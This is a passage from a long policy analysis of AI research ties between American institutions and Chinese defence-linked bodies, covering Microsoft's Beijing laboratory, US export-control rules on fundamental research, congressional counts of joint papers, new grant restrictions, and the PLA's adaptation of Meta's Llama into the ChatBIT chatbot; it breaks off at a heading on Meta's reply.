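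The laboratory also trains people who never join its permanent staff. It takes interns, runs a visiting programme for young academics and has long given fellowships to doctoral students. By 2017 it had named nearly 400 fellows, according to Microsoft Research, its parent division. MacroPolo's *The Talent* followed the 2009 and 2010 fellows who took their doctorates at Chinese universities and found that nearly half had worked abroad after graduating. China had few AI companies when those two classes graduated, so they may be a poor guide to later fellows.

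### The papers with the National University of Defense Technology

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory's researchers had written three papers in the previous year with colleagues from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The Irish Times' *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*, a reprint of the article, also reports that Microsoft ran "tech clubs" for students at that university, at Beihang and in Harbin. The three papers are public, so anyone can compare them with critics' fears.

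In *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2018) estimated the lighting in a scene from a photograph of a face in it. Skin is slightly oily and reflects light like a blurred mirror. Their neural network separates the resulting highlights from the rest of the face. The method then uses the shape of the face to trace each highlight back towards its source, and corrects for the blurring to produce a map of the light arriving from each direction. In a photograph with three faces, they located two lamps to within about half a metre.

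Their stated purpose was augmented reality, so that a virtual hat on a selfie would have convincing shadows. The article quotes Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, who said an intelligence agency could use the method to learn something about where a person of interest was. That is a reasonable inference, though a map of light sources reveals much less than a picture of the room. In South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s AI research with Chinese military university fuels concerns*, Helena Legarda, an analyst at a German research institute, said the joint work "could very well be contributing" to the crackdown in Xinjiang, where the authorities use facial recognition. The method of Yi and colleagues does not recognise faces, although they trained it on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs made for face-recognition research, which the company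 withdrew in 2019.

The other two papers were about machine reading, in which a program answers questions about a passage of text. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) covered questions that the passage does not answer. It described a system that proposes an answer and then checks whether the text supports it. The system scored 74.2 on a public test on which people scored 89.5. *Attention-Guided Answer Distillation for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2018) described a single model trained to imitate the combined output of twelve models of the same design. It ran twelve times faster than all twelve together, with almost no loss of accuracy. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, told the Financial Times that machine reading could help the government censor text at scale.

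Minghao Hu of the military university was first author on both reading papers and did the work as an intern at Microsoft's laboratory. An American company was training a student of the PLA's main science university in person, and that training is probably more valuable than the published methods, which other groups soon surpassed. The PLA wants software that extracts information from documents, as its later requests for DeepSeek-based systems show. But nobody has publicly shown that it used any of these three methods, or that Hu's experience at Microsoft contributed to a military system.

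Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental research with scholars around the world, obey American and local law, and publish the results so that everyone can benefit.

### Which activities need a licence

BIS had put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015, saying it had used American parts in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons work. The listing restricted exports to the university but did not ban writing papers with its staff. One of the reading papers reports experiments on a single Nvidia P100 chip. Sending that chip to the university would have required a licence, but letting an intern run experiments on it inside Microsoft's laboratory was not, in itself, an export to the university.

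Microsoft's ownership of the laboratory makes little difference to whether Microsoft needs a licence to share technology with it. Emailing a controlled chip design from headquarters in Redmond to a colleague in Beijing requires the same licence as emailing it to a stranger there. The most powerful AI chips also need a licence, although BIS may treat an application more favourably if the buyer is American-owned. However, American companies may share most controlled encryption technology with their foreign subsidiaries for internal development without a licence.

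Once Microsoft has lawfully sent technology to the laboratory, showing it to a Chinese employee there is not a further export, because the technology is already in that person's country. The licence may still limit who can see it. Showing the technology to a visiting scholar from South Korea counts as a reexport to South Korea. If the Chinese employee sees the technology in Redmond while on a work visa, that is a deemed export to China.

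Work that begins in Beijing is largely outside these rules. An algorithm that Chinese staff develop in China, even with an American company's money, is subject to the EAR only if it meets one of the tests for foreign-made products, such as having enough controlled American content. If the laboratory sends a copy to Redmond, the rules cover that copy while it is in the United States, but the original in Beijing remains outside them. Much of the laboratory's most valuable output could therefore go to another Chinese organisation without a US licence, even before publication.

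Publication then removes most of the remaining control. Microsoft (2023) told the Senate, as a reassurance, that the laboratory's research is "made public and freely available globally". American researchers do benefit from this too, but the National University of Defense Technology can also read everything the laboratory publishes.

The rules are weakest when an employee resigns, because a researcher who takes only experience to a Chinese company needs no licence, and experience is usually what the new employer is paying for. If the researcher also takes controlled American files from the laboratory, the technology has a new end user. That is an in-country transfer and may need a licence. Microsoft could also sue for the theft of trade secrets.

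Separate rules limit the support Americans can give, but only for certain weapons projects, military-intelligence users and some work on advanced chip production in China. These rules apply to any American citizen at the laboratory but not to its Chinese staff, and a subsidiary that Microsoft incorporated in China is generally not a "US person" either.

### Microsoft's own limits

Export law leaves so much open that Microsoft's own restrictions matter more. The company says they go beyond what the law requires. In written answers to senators after a hearing in September 2023, Microsoft said that the laboratory did no joint research with staff or students of Chinese military institutes and barred those students from internships, fellowships and grants. It said the laboratory also did not work with academics employed by Chinese universities on the Entity List or on the Unverified List, which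 BIS keeps for organisations it has been unable to check. Outside collaborations in China could not involve facial recognition or synthetic media (fabricated images, sound and video).

Microsoft also restricted the laboratory's own projects, including in quantum computing, according to tech4sn. In the autumn of 2022 it kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, the language model of its partner OpenAI. BIS had no rule written for AI models at the time, so this appears to have been the company's choice. (Microsoft has since sold Chinese companies access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.)

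It is unclear when the limits on recruitment began. In the spring of 2022, students at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications reported that the laboratory had stopped taking interns from their university and from the Seven Sons of National Defence. According to later accounts, the policy covered every university on the Entity List. Jeffrey Ding, who translated a Chinese article on the subject for the newsletter ChinAI, found that people disagreed about the policy's scope and date. Some thought it was less than a year old, while a former employee, Guolin Ke, wrote that it dated back to press reports in 2019 about the laboratory's work with Harbin Institute of Technology.

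The laboratory's papers suggest that any 2019 rule was not a full ban. GraphCodeBERT, a model for analysing computer code published in September 2020, had interns from Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology among its authors. Beihang had been on the Entity List since 2001 and Harbin for about three months. BEiT, published in June 2021, is a method in which a model learns about images by filling in missing patches. Its first author was another intern from Harbin Institute of Technology, and a member of that university's staff was a co-author. Both papers describe general methods with obvious civilian uses, and publishing them was lawful.

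A later paper appears to come from the kind of partnership that Microsoft told the Senate the laboratory did not have. In May 2024 researchers from Beihang and Microsoft published MoRA, a method for adapting a large language model to a new task with fewer computing resources. Beihang faculty members contributed, as did Furu Wei, a co-author of the 2018 reading papers who is now the laboratory's chief scientist. However, the paper lists the Microsoft researchers' affiliation only as Microsoft, without naming the laboratory, and the collaboration may have begun before the Senate answers. Microsoft's wording also leaves a gap for students, because the ban on internships covered "military institutes" and the Seven Sons formally belong to a civilian ministry.

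The limits also affect where students go to work. Ding quotes a student at a listed university who wrote that its graduates were going mainly to Huawei, military units and state-owned enterprises, none of which the Entity List prevented from hiring them. This is one anonymous comment, but it describes an obvious drawback of the policy. Excluding Beihang students keeps them away from Microsoft's researchers and may make them more likely to work in the defence industry.

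Chinese law appears to allow the state to demand help from the laboratory, and Microsoft's limits cannot rule that out. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company does not comply with the legal duty to work with the Chinese government (The Washington Times, 2024). Microsoft had already told the Senate that it rejected all 25 requests for customer data from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022. Those figures suggest that a large foreign company can sometimes refuse, but they concern customer data, not research. A Chinese researcher who personally receives such a request has much less protection than Microsoft.

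### New laboratories and the offer to move staff

American officials had begun asking Microsoft whether it could keep an advanced laboratory in Beijing. They worried that China might hack or infiltrate it, or that its researchers would leave for companies close to the state. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was seeking visas to move some of its best people to Vancouver. China Economic Review's *Microsoft shift AI experts out of China* gives the report's estimate as 20 to 40 staff and says the plan was also meant to stop Chinese companies from poaching them. Microsoft gave a milder account, saying that the new Canadian laboratory would recruit from several countries and work under the one in Beijing, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from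 China to Canada* (2023) reports that the laboratory denied it was leaving China.

In Vancouver the researchers could use OpenAI's systems and the computing power they lacked in Beijing, but some legal obstacles remain. If Microsoft shows controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen in Canada on a work permit, that normally counts under the EAR as a reexport to China until the person becomes a Canadian permanent resident, with exceptions for some permanent employees whom the company has screened. The move makes the most difference to things that depend on location, such as access to the best chips, and to restrictions that Microsoft imposed itself.

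Microsoft made a much larger offer in 2024. In May, Semafor reported that the company had invited 700 to 800 employees in China to consider moving to countries including the United States, Ireland and Australia. Most were Chinese engineers in cloud computing and machine learning, and they were free to stay. According to a later Reuters report in Business Standard, Microsoft made the offer to 1,000 top engineers and only about a third accepted. Microsoft confirmed the offers but not the numbers. Most of the recipients must have worked outside the laboratory, which has about 200 people, so the acceptance rate is only a rough guide to what its researchers would do.

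Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. These jobs let them do advanced research and stay close to their families. US controls had already restricted what Microsoft's staff in China could use, which presumably made working for the company less attractive.

Microsoft has kept the Beijing laboratory and added other sites. Microsoft Research (1998), on a page updated in May 2026, lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore laboratory, which opened in 2025, has built ties with the local government, universities and companies, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026).

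### Google's AI China Center

Google announced a smaller venture, the Google AI China Center in Beijing, in December 2017, and said it would do basic research. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was of "direct benefit" to the Chinese military, and President Trump repeated the charge. Google denied working with the Chinese military. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) called the assertion vague, and said Dunford later explained that he meant AI research in Beijing. Dunford was making the general argument about military-civil fusion, that civilian research in China ends up with the PLA. The case against Microsoft is more specific because it rests on named papers and a named military university.

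### The argument over closing the laboratory

The New York Times and Reuters have reported that Microsoft's leaders considered closing the Beijing laboratory. But Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said in 2024 that there had been "no discussion or advocacy" to do so.

Critics argue that Microsoft trained America's main rival in AI. *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says that several of DeepSeek's top engineers learned their skills at the laboratory, and that Microsoft transferred knowledge that strengthened China's military and surveillance state. Reuters also lists senior leaders at DeepSeek among the laboratory's alumni, which is consistent with the first claim. Megvii gives some support to the claim about surveillance. The public evidence that China's military benefited is much weaker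 and depends mostly on where alumni went to work.

Sheehan also thought that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never founded the laboratory. The effect of closing it later is less clear. Sheehan imagined that Washington had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012, three years before ResNet. The researchers might have moved to Redmond and stayed with American companies, or they might just as well have gone to Baidu, which opened its own deep-learning institute in 2013, and published from there. The worst outcome for the United States would have been if they had continued the work in a military-linked laboratory that kept its results secret.

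The response to the 2024 offer makes the second path look more likely than it did when Sheehan wrote. Most of the engineers declined to move abroad, and many of the senior ones who quit joined Chinese institutions. If the laboratory's researchers felt the same way, closing it would send many of them to Chinese employers at once, and Microsoft would lose its say over what they work on.

That does not fully answer the critics, because keeping the laboratory open also supplies those employers, more slowly, with people Microsoft has trained. The balance depends on how much a young researcher still learns there that a good Chinese company could not teach. That was probably a great deal in 2005, but it must be less now that DeepSeek and Alibaba train leading models of their own and Microsoft keeps some of its most advanced work out of Beijing.

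## University research with Chinese defence institutions

American universities, like Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, have written joint papers with Chinese defence institutions, hosted their visitors and trained their students. But the universities are far more numerous, and the US government pays for much of their research. Since September 2025 a congressional committee has counted thousands of government-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, and federal agencies have begun to deny funding for some of this work. Export law does not restrict most open research, whoever the foreign partner is.

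### The fundamental research exclusion

In the early 1980s US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American campuses. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the government would classify the research it needed to keep secret and leave the rest open. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, still follows the directive in defining fundamental research as basic or applied research at colleges, universities and laboratories whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly.

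Under section 734.8 of the EAR, technology and software that arise during fundamental research or result from it are not "subject to the EAR", provided that the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The Entity List and the military end-user rule apply only to items that are subject to the EAR, so neither restricts the results of fundamental research, even if the partner is Beihang or the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

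Limits on publication can end the exclusion. A sponsor may read a draft to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, as long as this delays publication only briefly. If the sponsor can veto the paper, the exclusion no longer applies. Researchers also lose the exclusion for any results they decide to keep secret, perhaps to start a company, and those results are subject to the EAR from then on.

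The fundamental research exclusion covers only information that results from the research, so it never covers equipment. If a chip company gives a laboratory unpublished design information, showing it to a Chinese doctoral student is a deemed export, even if the student will publish all the resulting work.

Losing the exclusion does not automatically mean that an export needs a licence, which still depends on the usual factors of item, destination, user and use. Much AI code falls into the broad EAR99 category, which an ordinary Chinese university can usually receive without a licence. For a university on the Entity List, the requirement depends on its entry, because some entries cover everything subject to the EAR and others leave out EAR99 items.

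Suppose a professor in Texas and a colleague at Beihang write a paper on how a group of small drones can follow a moving object when some lose sight of it. The professor emails a draft to the colleague in Beijing. The EAR treat a manuscript as published once its author sends it to a co-author intending to make it public if a journal accepts it, so the email needs no licence.

The two then work on the code in a shared online folder. If they plan to release it with the paper, the unfinished versions are also outside the EAR. But if the professor writes a faster version and keeps it for a start-up, that version is subject to the EAR, and sending it to Beihang may need a licence. Sharing a manufacturer's confidential flight software that the professor used for testing may also need one.

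Next, the colleague's training runs keep failing, and the professor spends several evenings on video calls working out why. These calls probably need no licence either, because general skill is not controlled technology and anything specific to the new method is part of research they intend to publish. A year later the colleague asks for help fitting the method to a particular military drone. This is no longer fundamental research, so unpublished technology could now need a licence, and the State Department's rules on defence services could cover the advice itself. But if the colleague doesn't mention what the drone is for, the later calls may sound much like the earlier ones.

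The calls are probably more useful to Beihang than the paper, which anyone can read. The calls leave no public record, so outsiders have to measure this kind of transfer by counting papers.

### The congressional counts

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, is the best-known attempt. Committee staff used a commercial database of research publications to find about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had Chinese partners. They then researched the Chinese institutions and authors, mostly through Chinese-language sources, and linked over 700 of the papers to China's "defense research and industrial base".

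Later statements give different figures for the same study. *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, put the defence-linked papers at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. At a July hearing, Moolenaar (2026) gave the total as about 2,400 papers in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*. The report's summary lists over 300 Pentagon grants, but an Associated Press article in The Republic, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, gives some 700. According to the article, $2.5 billion was the value of the grants. A large grant can support dozens of papers, most of them with no Chinese author, so the sum spent on joint work must be much smaller.

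The defence category is also wide. It includes the PLA, the Seven Sons universities and every university that the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence helps to run. One of these, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is among China's largest general universities and has many scientists who do no military work. The committee's similar count for the Energy Department shows how much this breadth matters. According to Moolenaar, the committee found roughly 4,350 papers with Chinese partners. More than half were connected to defence institutions, but only a little over 200, or about 5 percent of the total, involved the Seven Sons.

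The Pentagon count of 1,400 is a poor guide to how much AI research the Pentagon has paid for with Chinese partners, because it also covers hypersonic flight, advanced materials, semiconductors and quantum sensing. Of the first six case studies in *Fox in the Henhouse*, four are about thin films, two-dimensional materials, metal alloys and quantum physics. Another concerns the mathematics of automated decisions, which is close to AI. The sixth is about neural mechanisms and has co-authors from Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which runs a large AI supercomputer and ranges for practising cyberattacks.

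The committee's August 2026 report on Harvard, written with the House education committee, has even less to do with AI. According to the reporter Aldgra Fredly, it mainly concerns the more than $600 million that Harvard received from China. It also counts 140 publications that Harvard researchers wrote with colleagues at Chinese universities, including one of the Seven Sons. These are presumably a selection, since Harvard scientists write far more papers than that with Chinese colleagues. Fredly's example is a 2023 paper on magnetic materials with a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology.

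Moolenaar has made a more direct allegation about AI research at the University of Washington. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), he said that the university and Texas A&M may have broken their NSF contracts and US export rules. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, DC, describes the letter. Both universities had received NSF money to improve research security. His evidence includes many papers by University of Washington scholars, some on AI. Because of the exclusion, a joint paper alone could hardly prove an export violation. Investigators would need to show that the researchers also shared something controlled, or had agreed to keep part of the work secret.

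### A paper whose authors apparently moved

The first case study in *Fox in the Henhouse* shows that a single entry in such a count can be hard to interpret. The committee describes a 2025 paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang, with funding from the US Navy, the US Army and NASA. The paper appears to be *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, by Duan, Savas and colleagues, which was online by December 2021.

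A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a system that changes partly by chance and partly in response to someone's actions. Duan and colleagues study how to identify which of several such models describes a real system by choosing actions and observing the results. An online shop, for example, might have a model for each type of customer and choose recommendations that reveal a customer's type.

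For two candidate models, they consider every possible history *h* of states and actions and calculate

B = Σ √(P₁(*h*) × P₂(*h*)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to that history. B is 1 if the models predict exactly the same behaviour and 0 if no history is possible under both. They show that the chance of picking the wrong model shrinks to zero over time only if B does, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds a way of choosing actions to achieve this, if there is one.

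Duan and colleagues mention medical decisions, recommendation systems and detecting computer intruders as applications. The committee lists autonomous systems, electronic warfare and directing surveillance. Both lists are plausible, because identifying the type of opponent one faces is the same mathematical problem as identifying the type of customer. The Navy presumably saw military uses too, since its grant was for planning the missions of autonomous swarms.

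In the 2021 version, however, none of the five authors gave a Chinese address. Four were in Texas or Arizona and one was at Oxford. By 2025 the paper's affiliations included two Chinese universities, and the committee does not mention Oxford. The most likely explanation is that two of the authors had taken jobs in China. The Army grant that the committee cites began in August 2023, 20 months after the method became public.

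Still, if two people with experience of Pentagon-funded research now work at institutions with defence ties, their move may help China more than the paper does. But that transfer happened when Chinese universities hired them, as it did with many of Microsoft's former researchers, and a ban on joint projects would not have prevented it. The committee acknowledges in a footnote that peer review takes time, but it does not appear to adjust its totals for authors who have changed jobs. The totals also leave out collaborations that produced no paper or whose authors did not acknowledge their funding.

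Some of the committee's evidence is stronger. Its fourth case study is a 2025 paper on two-dimensional materials, funded by US Air Force and Navy research offices, with co-authors from the National University of Defense Technology. That university is part of the PLA, so nobody has to infer the military connection from a colleague's later career. The committee also obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body, about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. If the document is genuine, it is evidence of military benefit, which a count of papers cannot provide, although Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate their achievements to their superiors. However, it concerns materials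 science, and the committee has no comparable evidence for its AI examples.

### Two Chinese AI laboratories

A December 2025 study by the consultancy Strategy Risks, funded by the Human Rights Foundation, looked specifically at AI laboratories. The foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarises the study, which covers Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). Zhejiang Lab's partners include six PLA institutes. SAIRI's director is a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group, the state defence conglomerate.

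Strategy Risks examined all of the roughly 11,000 papers the two laboratories published between 2020 and August 2025 and found that about 3,000 had overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). Those co-authors were in the United States, Britain and other countries. The share of papers about AI is higher than in the congressional counts, but not all are about AI, since the examples also include optics and medical imaging.

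American public funding appears in the papers less often than the headline suggests. For SAIRI, the foundation reports 13 acknowledgements of the NSF, three of the National Institutes of Health and one of the Office of Naval Research. None of these means that SAIRI received a grant. Usually an American co-author has the grant, which Strategy Risks calls a loophole because agencies check grant recipients but not their co-authors.

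In 2024, Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University produced a paper, with NSF and Navy funding, on tracking many objects at once in video. Police can use this to follow people through a crowd, and military drones can use it to follow vehicles. AlphaTracker, a joint project of SAIRI and American universities, is a weaker example. The foundation describes it as able to monitor individuals continuously in crowded settings, while NTD adds that it is a tool for studying animal behaviour. The techniques for tracking animals and people overlap, so the concern has some basis, but one could say the same of most computer vision research.

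Strategy Risks focuses mainly on surveillance and human rights, and its evidence about the PLA consists of institutional ties. This evidence shows that American researchers helped produce knowledge at laboratories with military partners, but the papers cannot establish whether any of those partners used it.

### Conditions on federal money

The US government has mostly changed the conditions on research grants rather than narrowing the exclusion. Until recently, scientists could use Pentagon grants for fundamental research with companies that the Pentagon had named as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon also did not check on projects after awarding grants, even when it had required precautions.

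Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any institution on its Section 1286 list, starting in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Department of War. The list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to American research. After a July 2026 update, it had 130 entries in China, Russia and Iran, according to *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List* (Smith, 2026).

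The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 9 December 2025 that went further. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael barred this kind of funding for companies on the Section 1260H list. He also ordered a shared store of risk reviews, automated vetting where practicable, and damage assessments of selected cases from the committee's reports, to begin within 45 days. The damage assessments could be the most useful of these measures, because the department can question researchers and read grant files to find out what they shared beyond the published paper.

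The Pentagon issued new rules for judging grant proposals in March 2026, and they took effect by 8 May, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026). The rules combine 13 government blacklists, including the Entity List. The Pentagon will not fund a university project that plans to collaborate with a listed institution, employ its staff as partners or use its equipment. If an American applicant has written papers with someone at a listed institution in the past five years, the Pentagon requires precautions but may still fund the project. Under the rules, co-authorship alone is not enough to refuse a proposal. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* adds that the Pentagon has introduced annual spot checks on some awards.

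Under these rules, the professor in Texas could not use Pentagon money for the drone paper with Beihang, but could still write it with private money or in spare time without breaking export law. The rules' definition of "affiliation" also excludes undergraduate and graduate students, although students were one of the main ways knowledge left Microsoft's laboratory.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a July statement, the House Select Committee on China welcomed an NSF plan to stop its funds from supporting work with listed institutions and to bar leading researchers on its grants from holding posts there. In May the NSF had also closed the accounts of ineligible users in a programme that gives researchers supercomputer time, according to the committee's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026).

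On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had told about 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions of concern and report by the end of the month (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026, *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*). Most of the foreign institutions are Chinese, according to *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* lists Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell among the recipients, and reports that universities that fail to comply could lose money from the Pentagon's main research funders. Two weeks is enough time to search contracts and publication records, but probably not to find out what individual researchers have been telling their colleagues in China.

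### The proposed SIRA Act

The Section 1286 ban is law, but most of the other conditions are agency policies that a later administration could drop. Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks have introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which would impose a similar ban on all federal research money. It was still a proposal in October 2026, according to Financial Express. The bill is narrower than the SAFE Research Act that Moolenaar introduced in 2025, which would also have barred the Pentagon from funding any university that partnered with certain foreign institutions.

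A draft amendment to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how such a ban could work. It does not name the SIRA Act but closely matches descriptions of it. It would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with an institution on a US blacklist, or with anyone associated with such an institution. Collaboration would include joint projects, shared data, visiting posts, joint supervision of students and co-authorship. The draft makes exceptions for material freely available to everyone and for papers with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. An agency could waive the ban case by case but would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

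The draft is stricter than the Pentagon's rules in one important respect, because it would count co-authorship itself as forbidden collaboration. Duan and colleagues' paper illustrates the possible consequences. If a member of an American team took a job at Beihang while a paper was under review, the others might have to remove a rightful author, find funding without federal conditions or ask for a waiver. The draft exempts people who are named on a paper without their knowing consent, but not people whose colleagues change employers. The implementing guidance could address this, perhaps by taking into account where the authors worked when they did the research.

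The ban's reach would also depend on how complete the blacklists are. A Chinese laboratory that has military partners but is not itself listed would stay eligible for collaboration, unless an agency decided that the individual scientist involved was "associated" with a listed institution. SAIRI's director, who comes from a sanctioned conglomerate, might meet that description, but an ordinary staff member probably would not.

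### Openness and its costs

Universities can make a good case against broad restrictions. The results of fundamental research will be public whoever conducts it, so a ban on joint papers does not stop the PLA from reading them. The United States also learns from the exchange. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote *AI entanglements* for European governments, but its observation that knowledge increasingly flows both ways as China becomes a leader in AI research also applies to the United States. After the August audit order, experts told Times Higher Education that the "steady erosion" of research ties was against both countries' interests (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). The Pentagon partly agrees, since its own rules describe international collaboration as important for fundamental research.

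The committee replies that China does not reciprocate this openness, since Beijing has restricted foreign access to the country's largest database of academic papers and Chinese government plans explicitly encourage scientists abroad to bring technology home. It is right about the imbalance, but restricting American researchers in return helps only if joint work gives Chinese institutions something they could not get by reading published research. Joint work gives them little extra when the result is a finished paper with public code, but years of shared supervision, or regular help with experiments that fail, could give them much more. The case for restrictions is therefore better for long partnerships with places like the National University of Defense Technology than for every paper that carries a listed university's name.

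The other objection is about fairness, and it comes largely from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in November 2018. The programme was meant to fight economic espionage, and some of its cases did involve the theft of trade secrets, but many of its university cases accused scientists of hiding Chinese posts or funding on grant forms, without alleging that they had passed on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, and a few months later, in January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer. Prosecutors won some cases, including one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. MIT Technology Review found in late 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the programme's defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter of all defendants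 had been convicted. Some of those not convicted were abroad and could not be tried.

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence of racial bias by prosecutors, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create that impression. Many scientists of Chinese descent said they had become afraid to apply for federal grants. If these scientists leave for China as a result, the programme will have caused the kind of transfer it was meant to prevent.

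In October 2026 Moolenaar's committee tried to answer these critics by releasing more than 700 pages of investigative files from the NSF's inspector general. According to The Tribune, the files describe undisclosed jobs at Chinese institutions, payments from them and places in Chinese recruitment programmes, in some cases over several years and several grants. The committee argues that such a pattern cannot be a paperwork error, which is reasonable where a researcher concealed a second salary for years. But its accompanying report is titled *How to Stop China's Theft of America's Taxpayer-Funded Research*, and failing to disclose a job is not theft. Whether researchers disclose a post in China does not establish how much valuable research they transfer there.

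The files also include recommendations to suspend or debar researchers, which cuts them off from federal funding. The committee wants agencies to use these powers more often. Suspension and debarment are quicker than prosecution, require less proof and don't require a criminal charge. That spares some people the ordeal that Chen and Hu went through, but no jury tests the evidence. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, the Government Accountability Office found in January 2026 that agencies had safeguards against foreign influence on research but had not assessed whether they could apply them without discrimination.

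## Meta's Llama and the military chatbot ChatBIT

A company that publishes an AI model usually doesn't know who will use it, unlike a university scientist who writes a paper with a colleague at Beihang. Meta released a family of language models called Llama between 2023 and 2025. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, two of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on one of these models. Nothing public suggests that Meta had any contact with them.

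### How the researchers built ChatBIT

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. Three of the six authors listed Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, as their affiliation, and a fourth listed Minzu University, which is civilian. The other two belonged to separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science. The paper appeared in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology.

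General language models often produce false statements that sound confident, which makes them unreliable for intelligence work. To reduce this problem, the researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small, specialised set of examples. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) links the paper to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing requirements by leaving the model's existing parameters unchanged and training small matrices added to them.

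Reports disagree about which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang's Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, which made the case widely known in November 2024, called it Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023. But Meta (2023) announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives 18 July as the release date of Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues' abstract names LLaMA-13B, the usual name for the first-generation model with 13 billion parameters. They also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on the first LLaMA. ChatBIT's base model is therefore much more likely to be first-generation, which matters legally because Meta released the two generations on different terms.

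### What the tests measured

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, and that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The abstract does name the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher than Vicuna on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. The abstract does not give the scores themselves. An answer can share most of its wording with the reference and still get the crucial fact wrong, so the measures provide little evidence about whether ChatBIT invents fewer facts.

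The 90 percent figure comes from a test that did not involve ChatBIT. In the test, which LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) calls "fun and non-scientific", several chatbots answered 80 questions and GPT-4 was used only to grade the answers. The Vicuna chatbot's total score was 92 percent of ChatGPT's.

Vicuna was probably a weak baseline. Meta had trained the first LLaMA mainly on languages that use the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so models built on it started with little Chinese. The test questions were probably in Chinese, which would favor a version fine-tuned on Chinese military text. Cheung describes two sample questions, including one about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not, but the researchers chose those examples.

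### Meta's reply

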